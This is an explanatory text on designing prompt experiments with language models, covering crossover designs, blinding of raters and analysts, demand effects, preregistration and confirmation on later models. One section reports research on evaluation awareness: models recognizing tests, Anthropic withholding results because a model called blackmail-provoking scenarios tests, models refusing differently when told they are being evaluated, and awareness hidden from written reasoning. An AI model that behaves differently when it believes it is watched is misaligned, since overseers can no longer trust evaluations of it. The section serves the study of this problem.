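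Copying a conversation would fix this. The researcher stops the conversation after a question, writes a refusal as the model's reply in one copy and an answer in the other, and then asks both copies the same next question. Only the inserted reply differs, so any average difference in what follows must come from it. Doing this on two turns in a row gives four histories (refusal then refusal, refusal then answer, answer then refusal, and answer then answer), much like the AA, AB, BA and BB groups in a four-sequence crossover trial.

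### Changing the subject is not a washout

Changing to an unrelated topic is not a reliable way to clear out an earlier treatment, because models sometimes still treat the old topic as relevant. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined the openings of unrelated conversations and asked ten models, at each turn, whether the user had changed topic and which earlier turns were still relevant. After a change of topic, the correct answer to the second question is "none". Their over-carry rate is the share of topic changes at which a model still selected at least one earlier turn.

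| Model | Over-carry rate, factual questions | Over-carry rate, personal chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6% | 11% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 95% |

A model could recognize a change of topic and still select old turns. In personal chats, GPT-4o mini labeled topic changes more accurately than the other nine models, except for o3 when it was given a cue, yet it selected old turns every time. Adding a phrase that announced the new topic lowered the rate of selecting old turns in those chats from 31% to 18% for o3, but only from 100% to 97% for GPT-4o mini.

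The measure records which turns a model lists as relevant, not whether those turns changed its answers. A model could list an old turn that had no effect on its answers, or omit one that did. To find out whether a new topic removes the effect of a distressing story, a researcher would have to ask the same questions after the change of topic, with and without the story earlier in the context window. Any neutral conversation used as a gap adds text of its own, so both arms need the same one.

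### When persistence is the question

When a researcher wants to know how long an effect lasts, a washout would remove the effect they want to measure. A company might ask whether one abusive customer makes a support agent less helpful to the next, or whether a companion chatbot with memory changes over months of sad conversations. Testing the chatbot in a new session with memory off would miss that change, however large. The useful comparison is between new sessions with memory on and new sessions with it off.

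Medicine studies effects over time in a single patient with N-of-1 trials, which switch one person between treatments repeatedly, in random order. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, defines what such a trial estimates as the average period treatment effect:

average period treatment effect = mean over periods of [Y(treated) − Y(control)]

This is like the average treatment effect in an ordinary trial, but it averages over one person's periods instead of over many people. It can show whether a treatment works for this patient, but it gives little information about anyone else.

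Daza describes a trial in which two researchers tested the effect of sleep loss on themselves over eight three-day periods. In each treatment period, they slept no more than four hours on the first night and at least six on each of the next two, to recover. Only one researcher supplied enough data. Sleep loss at first seemed to raise that person's blood sugar slightly (p = .023), but the effect disappeared after the researchers revised their statistical model (p = .66). When there are only eight periods and neighboring days tend to be alike, a result can depend heavily on how the analysis handles time.

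The same design could suit the support agent. Each morning for 40 days, a researcher randomly sends it either an abusive or an ordinary message, then scores its work on a standard set of requests. If the agent keeps notes, yesterday's abuse may still affect today's score, and the researcher has to decide whether that is contamination or part of the effect. The researcher could restore the notes every night to measure the effect of a single message, but leaving them alone and using longer periods would be better for measuring the effect of working under abuse.

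Unlike a patient, an agent can sometimes be copied. If the researcher can copy its notes and files each morning, one copy can receive the abusive message and the other the ordinary one. The researcher can then observe both outcomes for that day, and can keep both copies running for weeks to see whether their behavior diverges or converges. An N-of-1 trial is most useful when copying is impossible, as with a commercial chatbot whose stored memory users can't export.

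Some changes can't be reversed. Psychologists and teachers who study a skill that a student can't unlearn use single-case designs, which take repeated measurements before and after the change. A user who wants to know how a provider's update affected a chatbot has the same problem if the old version is gone. Many measurements before and after the update can show that behavior shifted at that point, but without random assignment, anything else that changed at the same time could be the cause.

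## Blinding the model, the rater and the analyst

The researchers who tested sleep loss on themselves knew which nights counted as treatment, and they chose how to analyze the results. Larger trials give these roles to different people and blind as many of them as possible. A prompt experiment has three roles: the model that receives the treatment, the rater (a person, a program or an LLM judge) that scores its outputs, and the analyst who turns the scores into a result. Researchers can blind raters and analysts much as they do in medicine. They can't hide a treatment from the model when it is part of the prompt, but they can leave out the hypothesis, the other arms and any sign that the request belongs to an experiment.

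### Demand effects in people and in models

Psychologists often work under the same restriction. Viewers can tell that a sad film is sad, and if a mood questionnaire follows, many will guess that the researcher expects them to report sadness. If they exaggerate to be helpful, the film's effect looks larger than it is. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Martin Orne, who drew attention to the problem in 1962, found that volunteers would do pointless sums for hours, tearing up each finished sheet, because an experimenter had asked them to. Researchers therefore hide the hypothesis from participants, often with a cover story.

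A model can show a similar effect without any wish to help. Its training text describes famous experiments and their results, so a prompt that resembles one of them may produce the textbook result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third of participants go along with the group. Bose showed the model a transcript containing five scripted wrong answers before asking for its answer. The "blind" prompt described a routine group task, while the "named" prompt told the model it was taking part in a replication of the Asch experiment. Another version replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols.

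| Model | Conformed on lines, blind | Lines, named | Symbols, blind | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. A researcher who had used only the named prompt would have concluded that this model conforms far more than people do. The label may have worked as an instruction, since it includes the word "conformity". Bose suggests testing wrong labels, such as one that calls the line task a study of something else. If the model still conformed under a wrong label, the word "conformity" couldn't be responsible.

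The size of the demand effect also depends on the experiment. Naming the study produced a large framing effect in gpt-oss-120B (its choices changed depending on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses). Naming the study did not change the sunk-cost effect (continuing a bad project because of money already spent), which was essentially absent throughout.

New material can help keep a model from recognizing a famous experiment. When Bose named the study and also gave the larger Llama model an agreeable persona, the model conformed on 46% of the line questions but only 4% of the symbol questions. We would expect this pattern if the model were reproducing a study it already knew.

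A model can recognize a well-known questionnaire even when the prompt doesn't name it. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) used 100 statements from a test of the "Big Five" personality traits. Given five of the statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 received 20 statements at once instead of one, its average score for openness rose from 3.31 to 4.09 out of 5, and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, scores moved in the socially desirable direction by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

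Adding statements makes the test easier to recognize, but the model may also keep its answers consistent with one another. A cleaner comparison gave GPT-4 one statement at a time and told it that the statement came from a personality survey, which shifted its scores about as much as presenting five statements together. Rewording the statements didn't remove the bias, but reversing their meaning with negations roughly halved it. Asking one item per window, as the GPT-4 anxiety study did, should also make a questionnaire harder to recognize.

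Another remedy is to make every answer equally flattering. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built 30 pairs of personality statements matched for desirability. They asked nine models playing personas with known trait profiles to choose the statement in each pair that fit better, then compared the answers with those profiles. Ordinary rating scales produced large shifts toward desirable answers, while the matched pairs produced much smaller shifts and still mostly recovered the intended profiles.

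### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, resembles the loss of blinding that occurs when patients identify a drug by its taste. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was in a test. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios, meant to provoke behavior such as blackmail, were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kaplan notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model for a similar reason.

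*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 when asked to judge whether transcripts were tests, but a model may never make that judgment unprompted.

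Developers usually measure unprompted awareness by having an LLM judge look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

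These counts can miss awareness that the model doesn't put into words. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, so fewer remarks about tests wouldn't necessarily mean less awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in each of the six models studied. A third approach is to train a model to give a visible sign when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, only when it is being evaluated. If the hints appear but the reasoning never mentions a test, the model has recognized the test without saying so.

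A model that recognizes it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. According to the same paper, when researchers changed models' internal representation of being tested, the effects on safety-related behavior varied in size and direction. Adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models in another.

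A prompt experiment can be biased if the model recognizes that it is being tested more often in one arm than in another. For example, a distressing story placed before an exam question might make the prompt look more like a test, and the model might respond more cautiously for that reason alone. If the model recognizes the test equally often with and without an emotional sentence, the comparison is fair, although the result may not carry over to real use. Researchers should therefore report the recognition rate separately for each arm.

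When arms differ in how often the model recognizes a test, dropping the runs in which it mentioned one is useful as a secondary analysis but, like dropping refusals, can leave arms that are no longer comparable. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used this method to check a difference between cues in a user's message and cues returned by a tool. The difference did not shrink by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any of the 15 models, and it grew for some.

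### Telling a model that it is being tested

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, made the test setting itself the treatment. They took 20 requests, most of which tested a model's willingness to give harmful help, wrote two versions of each, and introduced every version in three ways. The introductions described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. With seven outputs for each combination, every model produced 840 outputs. The results for OLMo-3-Instruct were:

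| Introduction | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live interaction | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The model refused 11.8 points more often under the evaluation framing than under the neutral one (p = .007). The gap between evaluation and live use was only 4.3 points and wasn't significant. Without the neutral arm, the researchers might have concluded that mentioning an evaluation hardly affects refusals. The neutral arm's results raise the possibility that this model refuses more whenever a prompt identifies where the request came from.

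The other instruction-trained models, from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families, showed the opposite pattern, refusing 7 to 20 points less often under the evaluation framing than under the live one. A safety score from an obvious test could therefore make one model look more cautious than it is in use and another look less cautious.

Twenty requests are too few to settle this, and a single request accounted for 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. The word "safety" in the phrase "internal safety evaluation" could also make a model more cautious, regardless of the word "evaluation". Burnat and Davidson list this as a limitation. An introduction that mentioned an evaluation but not safety would separate the two effects. Burnat and Davidson also haven't yet compared the effect of the framing with the effect of switching between the two versions of each request, so the study has no paraphrase baseline.

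### A case for revealing the design

Hiding the design can also cause errors when a model simulates people. Gui and Toubia argue this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2025, first version December 2023), using grocery shopping as their example. They set 11 prices for each of 40 products, from zero to twice the regular price. For each product and price, they told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at the product at that price, and drew 50 answers on whether it would buy. They also put similar questions to about 1,000 people, at randomly chosen prices.

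People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated customers' purchases rose and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. To see why, they had the model fill in details missing from the prompt. As the stated price went up, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and more days before the product expired.

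Suppose a shopper usually pays $8 for a case of soda. In an experiment with people, a price of $12 is 50% higher than usual for that shopper. If the prompt says $12 and the model assumes that the customer paid $11 last time, the increase is only 9%, so the simulated customer has less reason to decline. The link between price and expiration date may also help explain the inverted U, because a very low price could suggest food about to go bad.

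Random assignment prevents this problem with people because the price a researcher picks can't change what a shopper paid last month, so on average the groups have the same past. A simulated shopper has no past until the model generates one, and the model does so after receiving the price. The imagined past therefore changes with the price, even when the price is assigned at random. Drawing more answers at each price only makes the estimate of this association more precise.

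Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. A prompt that states a price could be asking about either of these probabilities:

P(buy | price = $12) or P(buy | do(price = $12))

The probability that a customer buys at $12 can mean two things. It can mean the chance of a purchase in a situation where the price happens to be $12, perhaps because the store is expensive, or the chance after someone sets the price to $12 and changes nothing else. The experiment concerns the second, but models learn mostly from records of the first kind. If the two answers differ and the researcher uses the same prompt for both questions, no model can answer both correctly.

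One solution is to specify the missing details, but this can distort the decision. When the prompt for Coca-Cola fixed the competing price at $8.26, the simulated customers bought if and only if Coca-Cola cost no more than that. Real shoppers don't all check the price of the alternative. In another test, the average error in predicted purchase probabilities was 0.225 with 14 demographic details and fell to 0.097 when the researchers added a measure of spending habits, but rose again to 0.193 with 30 details.

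Revealing the design in the prompt improved predictions for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The new prompt said that the researchers had drawn the price at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomization. GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, so it still missed the real purchase rate by about 40 percentage points.

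But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behavior. Some of the improvement could come from asking the model to predict what customers do instead of acting as one. Adding an arm with the customer role and the design, and another with the expert role and no design, would separate the effect of the role from the effect of including the design.

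### When the model is the subject

This argument applies only partly to studies of a model's own behavior. A real shopper's last purchase doesn't depend on the price a researcher chooses, so a simulation in which it does is wrong. But "This is very important to my career" may lead a model to assume that the user is a professional with a deadline, and so to check its work more carefully. The same thing can happen when a real user writes that sentence, so the assumption is part of the sentence's effect on the model.

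Confounding is a problem again when the claim is narrower, such as that emotion matters regardless of who is asking. To test that claim, a researcher needs to keep the user's apparent occupation and purpose the same in both arms. Stating them in every prompt would help but could make them too prominent, as happened with the competing price in the Coca-Cola example.

Revealing the design is riskier here because it can create a demand effect. A researcher can measure how large by crossing the treatment with disclosure. Suppose the outcome is the percentage of replies in which the model double-checks its answer:

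| Prompt | Neutral sentence | Emotional sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design hidden | 30% | 33% | +3 points |
| Design revealed | 30% | 55% | +25 points |

The emotional sentence adds 3 points for ordinary users, who don't announce hypotheses. The other 22 points come from disclosing the hypothesis. Disclosure is especially likely to affect behavior that a model can easily produce on request, such as double-checking or reporting sadness. It is less likely to raise accuracy, because a model can't answer a hard question correctly just because the prompt reveals that the researcher hopes it will.

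Disclosure may also fail to do its job, as it did when Ren and colleagues told models that the brochure colors were random.

### Outputs that reveal their arm

A rater who never sees the prompt can often tell from the answer which prompt was used. A reply that begins "I understand how much your career means to you" almost certainly came from the emotional arm, and the rater's expectations can then affect the score.

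The simplest way to blind the rater is to show only what the score requires. For a multiple-choice question, a program can extract the letter and discard the rest. For longer answers, the researcher can remove greetings, references to the user's feelings and, as Xu and colleagues did, openings that name a persona. The same deletion rules should apply to every arm, because shortening only the treated answers would introduce a new difference between arms. The judge's instructions can also reveal the arm, so Burnat and Davidson removed the sentence about evaluation or live use before passing each request and answer to their judge.

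Stripping cues doesn't work when the cue is part of the outcome. If the rater is scoring empathy, deleting "I'm sorry you're going through this" deletes some of what the study measures. Full blinding isn't possible in that case, and the researcher needs a second outcome that doesn't depend on the rater's impression.

When a judge compares two answers side by side, the order of the answers matters too. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when the two are equally good. If the treated answer always comes first, a treatment with no effect on quality wins 60% of comparisons. Randomizing the order brings this back to 50% on average. Showing each pair in both orders does the same and also shows how often the verdict depends on position. Each comparison should have its own context window, since earlier verdicts can sway later ones.

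Removing names and labels may not hide which model wrote a text. In *EvalDetectBench*, judges from three companies all rated real conversations involving Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those involving other models. The difference remained after the researchers had other models rewrite up to the last nine messages. In a study that compares models as well as prompts, a judge might therefore respond to a familiar style.

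Some judges also score a text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models give a transcript a higher score when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This bias is small, but the largest persona effect Hu and colleagues found on such a scale was only 0.65 points.

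Researchers can adapt this test to their own experiments. They take one set of answers, randomly label each as coming from an emotional or a neutral prompt, show the judge the labels, and compare the scores for the two labels. Since the labels are random, any consistent difference comes from the judge's expectations.

Blinding doesn't make a judge accurate. If emotional prompts lead to longer answers and the judge favors longer ones, the treated arm will score higher even when the judge is blinded. Judges can also measure different things. Burnat and Davidson first used a judge that assessed whether the model had helped with a harmful task. When they replaced it with one that looked for unsafe content, most of the differences between model families were no longer significant. The two judges agreed little better than chance on most of the models.

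### Asking the judge to guess

After scoring is finished, the researcher can test the blinding by asking the judge, in a new window, which arm each output came from. The answers should include "don't know". Trialists summarize such guesses with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each arm:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses

An index of 0 is what random guessing would give, 1 means that every guess was right, and −1 means that every guess was wrong. Suppose the judge responds to 100 outputs from each arm:

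| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.3 |

With 100 outputs and no "don't know" answers, pure guessing usually gives an index between about −0.2 and 0.2. An index above that range in both arms suggests that the judge can identify both better than chance, and the researcher should remove more cues and try again. Looking at only one arm can mislead, because a judge that always guesses "emotional" gets an index of 1 in the emotional arm and −1 in the neutral arm without being able to tell them apart.

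A high index can also mean that the treatment works. If emotional prompts improve answers, and the judge expects them to, it can guess correctly from quality alone. Partly because of this ambiguity, the 2010 revision of the CONSORT checklist stopped asking trialists to report tests of blinding. With exam questions, a researcher can avoid this ambiguity by using only the questions on which both arms gave the same final answer. If the judge still guesses well, the wording of the responses reveals the arm.

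### Hiding the arms from the analyst

An analyst has to decide how to count refusals, which unreadable answers to recover, which questions to exclude and which judge to use. With two options for each decision, there are 16 possible analyses. If their results were independent, a treatment with no effect would have a 56% chance of reaching the 5% significance threshold in at least one. Results from the same data are correlated, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. An analyst who knows which arm is which can unintentionally favor the choices that help the hypothesis.

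As a basic precaution, a colleague or a script renames the arms A and B and keeps the key in a separate file. The analyst's copy of the data should leave out the prompts and their lengths, which would identify the arms. Even then, an analyst who expects the treatment to help will probably assume that the higher-scoring arm is the treated one.

Shuffling the labels hides more. For each question, a script randomly either keeps the two arm labels or swaps them. The analyst writes and debugs the whole analysis on this shuffled file, where any difference between the arms is due to chance, then locks the code by saving a dated copy that nobody may change. Only then does the code run on the real labels. Since the shuffled data contain no treatment effect, the analyst can't adjust the code to make that effect larger. (Committing to the judge's prompt as well is a matter for preregistration.)

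Many errors are still visible when the condition labels are shuffled. Bose initially classified refusals as unreadable answers because the program looked for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones. Refusals were the main finding in a task about dividing points between groups, and their rate ranged from 0% to 24% depending on the condition. An analyst working with shuffled labels could have noticed the many unreadable answers and fixed the program without knowing which condition would benefit.

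But shuffling would have hidden the differences between those conditions. The locked code therefore needs a rule for handling uneven refusals, and the researcher should report any later change separately from the original result. Bose also dropped a planned summary score after seeing the data, reasoning that a single number hid how much the five effects differed. Bose disclosed this decision, and it may well have been right, but the results influenced the choice of measure.

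An AI agent that does the analysis needs the same restrictions. The researcher should start it in a new window with only the shuffled file, and check that no column or file name contains a word such as "emotional".

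## Preregistration and confirmation on a later model

Even when locked analysis code keeps an analyst from adjusting the analysis to suit the result, a researcher can try twelve emotional sentences on four models beforehand and give the analyst only the best combination. Preregistration is meant to expose that earlier search. It is a public, dated commitment to the hypotheses, methods and analysis, made before the data exist.

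### What registration did for medicine and psychology

The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers didn't register these trials in advance, 17 of 30 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, when researchers registered all of them, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

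The best evidence that registration contributed to the drop is that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported success, about the same share as before registration. But Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have shown that registration caused the drop. Registration went from none of the trials to all of them around 2000, so anything else that changed then could also explain it. For example, routine heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help.

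In 2015, a large group called the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites these figures to argue that researchers who experiment on language models should adopt preregistration before they have a similar replication crisis.

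Some comparisons suggest that preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Another team found positive results in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports that parapsychologists used a forerunner of registered reports long before mainstream psychologists did, and that those reports also contained fewer significant results.

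*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), the most careful comparison, found much smaller differences than the others did. It matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics from the same years. Positive results made up 69% of the results in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect was smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference wasn't significant. Vaccaro cites this paper as evidence that preregistered studies find smaller effects, but it doesn't really show that.

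One reason for the disagreement may be that van den Akker and colleagues left out registered reports. Journals accept those before anyone knows the results, which also removes the bias toward publishing positive findings. All of these comparisons are also observational, and researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

### A search that costs cents

A prompt researcher can try another wording in seconds by editing a line, while a psychologist has to recruit and pay more participants. Vaccaro argues that experiments on models are unusually exposed because they combine cheap runs with many defensible choices. Ordinary benchmark tests are also cheap to run, but they use a fixed set of questions and a fixed score.

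Trying many versions of a useless treatment produces false positives, just as trying many analyses does. If each version has an independent 5% chance of reaching significance, 14 versions give about an even chance that at least one will. Horton and colleagues once gave figures of $1 and 30 seconds for an experiment of this kind, at which rate testing all 14 costs $14 and takes seven minutes. The researchers can then leave the 13 failures out of the paper. In the study that picked the best of eleven emotional sentences, readers could at least see the selection, because the researchers published all eleven scores.

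Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their own estimate toward it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each of the nine models. An index of 0 means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from clearly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. By choosing which models to report, a researcher could therefore find human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could support the finding with a "robustness check" on three models picked from the nine.

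The range is probably wider than a normal study could report, because each specification used only one question. Most researchers would average over several, which would narrow the range. Some of the variation may also come from real differences in how prone models are to anchoring. But real variation can mislead readers as much as noise does if a paper reports only the models that support its claim. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and doesn't draw conclusions about whether models anchor.

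### What to write down

Vaccaro proposes a registration template that covers the choices specific to models. Applied to the career sentence, it might look like this:

| What the researcher registers | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version and the planned dates of access |
| Prompts | Every word of both arms, including the system prompt |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, a limit on answer length, ten runs per question |
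| Pilot history | "We tried six sentences on three models, and this one did best" |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Both count as wrong, with no retries |
| LLM judge, if any | Its version, its full instructions and what happens if it refuses |
| Main outcome and test | Percentage correct, a paired test and the smallest effect that matters |
| Robustness checks | Every other sentence and model, with a promise to report them all |

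The pilot history is the least familiar entry. Vaccaro doesn't want to discourage trying out prompts, which is a normal part of designing an experiment. But a reader should be more skeptical of a prompt sentence that beat fourteen others in the pilot than of one the researcher wrote first and never changed.

A preregistered plan can include decisions that depend on early results if the researcher states the rule in advance. For instance, if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%, the researcher might switch to harder questions so that the treatment has room to improve accuracy. A researcher who thinks any single specification is arbitrary can register several, along with the method for combining their results.

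Preregistration is easier to fake for a language model experiment than for a drug trial. When doctors register a drug trial, nobody has yet treated the patients, so the results don't exist. Researchers can use a language model at any time, so they can run the complete experiment, register it and then run it again. At temperature 0, the second run's outputs will be nearly the same as the first's. Vaccaro's template has researchers confirm that they haven't begun collecting data, which makes cheating riskier for their reputation, but it can't stop someone who is willing to lie.

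### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory run uses the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody outside the company that develops the model can have tuned the registered prompts to it.

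The rule for choosing the later model has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. It specifies the model families, any minimum benchmark score or maximum price, and what to do if a company launches a new family. It also sets a limit on unreadable answers, and if a model exceeds that limit, the researcher moves to the next one.

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues needed effects that they knew to be false. They used models as measuring instruments in two tasks:

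- Models labeled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. All of the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the correct figure to be 0%. They counted a "hack" when a model labeled at least 3% as AI.
- Models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. No one had changed their diet between the two days, and the second day should win about half the time. A hack meant that a model chose it at least 53% of the time.

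They ran both tasks on 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations. Some configurations used slanted instructions, while others changed the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. Their main measure was

mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model ÷ all hacks that have a next model to test.

For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received the reviews ten at a time, it labeled 3% of them as AI, which counts as a hack. The next model released, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled 13%, so the hack carried over. The next, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labeled none, so a researcher who had registered the Sonnet result would have failed to confirm it on Gemini.

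In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, a mitigation rate of 73.9%. In the diary task, 32 of 44 failed, or 72.7%. The rate stayed at 60% or more when the researchers simulated a cheater who registers the most promising configuration. It stayed at 50% or more when they considered one company's models at a time, although those samples were small.

They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI's Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model. Seven configurations had produced a hack on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok. The sample is small, and all seven cases depend on the same new model. Even if the cases were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

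However, some hacks also worked on Grok 4.20. Across the two tasks, five configurations crossed the threshold, and only one of them had done so on the previous model. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then searched the configurations would have found something to report. Testing on a newer model would therefore have offered little protection without preregistration.

### How many would have failed anyway?

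The mitigation rate needs a comparison. Suppose that a configuration that produced a hack on one model was no more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Most hacks would still fail to carry over, because most results aren't hacks. The full results that Thomas and colleagues published make it possible to estimate how many:

| | Reviews | Diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results | 197 | 184 |
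| Results that counted as hacks | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Failures expected if hacks didn't persist at all | about 88% | about 76% |
| Failures observed | 74% | 73% |

In the review task, hacks carried over about twice as often as chance would predict, so some configurations really did mislead several models. In the diary task, a hack on one model gave almost no information about the next. Most of those hacks were probably ordinary fluctuation around 50%. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level at which a one-sided test on 100 items becomes significant. (Thomas and colleagues chose the lower bar on purpose, to make small shifts detectable.)

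Chance results of that kind would often disappear on new diaries even with the same model. Thomas and colleagues didn't rerun the false effects on the same models with new items, so their experiment can't show how much of the protection depends on changing the model. About one in four hacks still passed confirmation, so a confirmed result needs other support.

### A real effect can fail as well

A safeguard that blocked everything would have a perfect mitigation rate, so Thomas and colleagues also tested whether real effects survive. They resampled the diaries so that the second day truly had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs, in steps of five percentage points. When one model detected the effect, they checked whether the next model did too and, for comparison, whether the first model detected it again on another sample. The two detection rates were similar at every effect strength, with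 overlapping confidence intervals. This gives no sign of a large loss of real effects, though it isn't an equivalence test.

This result doesn't transfer to most prompt experiments. The food recorded in a diary has the same number of calories whichever model reads it, so two competent models should agree. When the model is the subject, the effect is a property of that model. An emotional sentence could raise one model's accuracy from 70% to 74%, while its successor scores 85% with or without the sentence. The protocol would then return a null result, even though the original finding was correct.

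The protocol changes the estimand from the sentence's effect on the model the researcher tested to its effect on the first eligible model released after a certain date. That suits a researcher who claims that language models in general respond to emotion, although a single new model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It is the wrong test for a company deciding whether to add the sentence to a product that runs on the current model. The 2024 replication of emotional prompts used mostly newer models, so it is also unclear which of the two effects it estimated.

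A researcher can separate the two possibilities by registering two confirmatory runs, one on the original model with new questions and one on the next model with the same questions. A colleague should write the questions after the registration date, so that nobody can try them beforehand.

| Original model, new questions | Next model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The effect is real and extends to at least one later model |
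| Effect | No effect | The effect is real but may be limited to the original model |
| No effect | No effect | The first result was probably luck or tuning |
| No effect | Effect | Unclear, and worth a new registered test |

Both runs need enough questions to detect the effect, or a finding of "no effect" will be weak evidence. The eligibility rule should also exclude a new model that already answers nearly everything correctly. Restricting eligibility to the original model's family keeps the confirmatory run closer to the original question, but it may make the run a weaker check if a company's models share the same quirks.

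The delay is short. For the models in the study, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days.

### Proving that the treatment arrived

When a preregistered experiment gives a null result, readers may object that the treatment never reached the model, perhaps because software cut off the prompt or dropped a field. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) show how to answer this objection in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*.

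One experiment tested whether background information helps a model transcribe speech. The recordings were about 10.6 hours of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, on 19 sides of old cassettes. One arm had no prompt, a second had general instructions, and a third had the speakers' names, a short biography and a list of local terms. The outcome was the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in a corrected transcript. In earlier work on air traffic control, Cochran had found that prompts roughly halved this rate.

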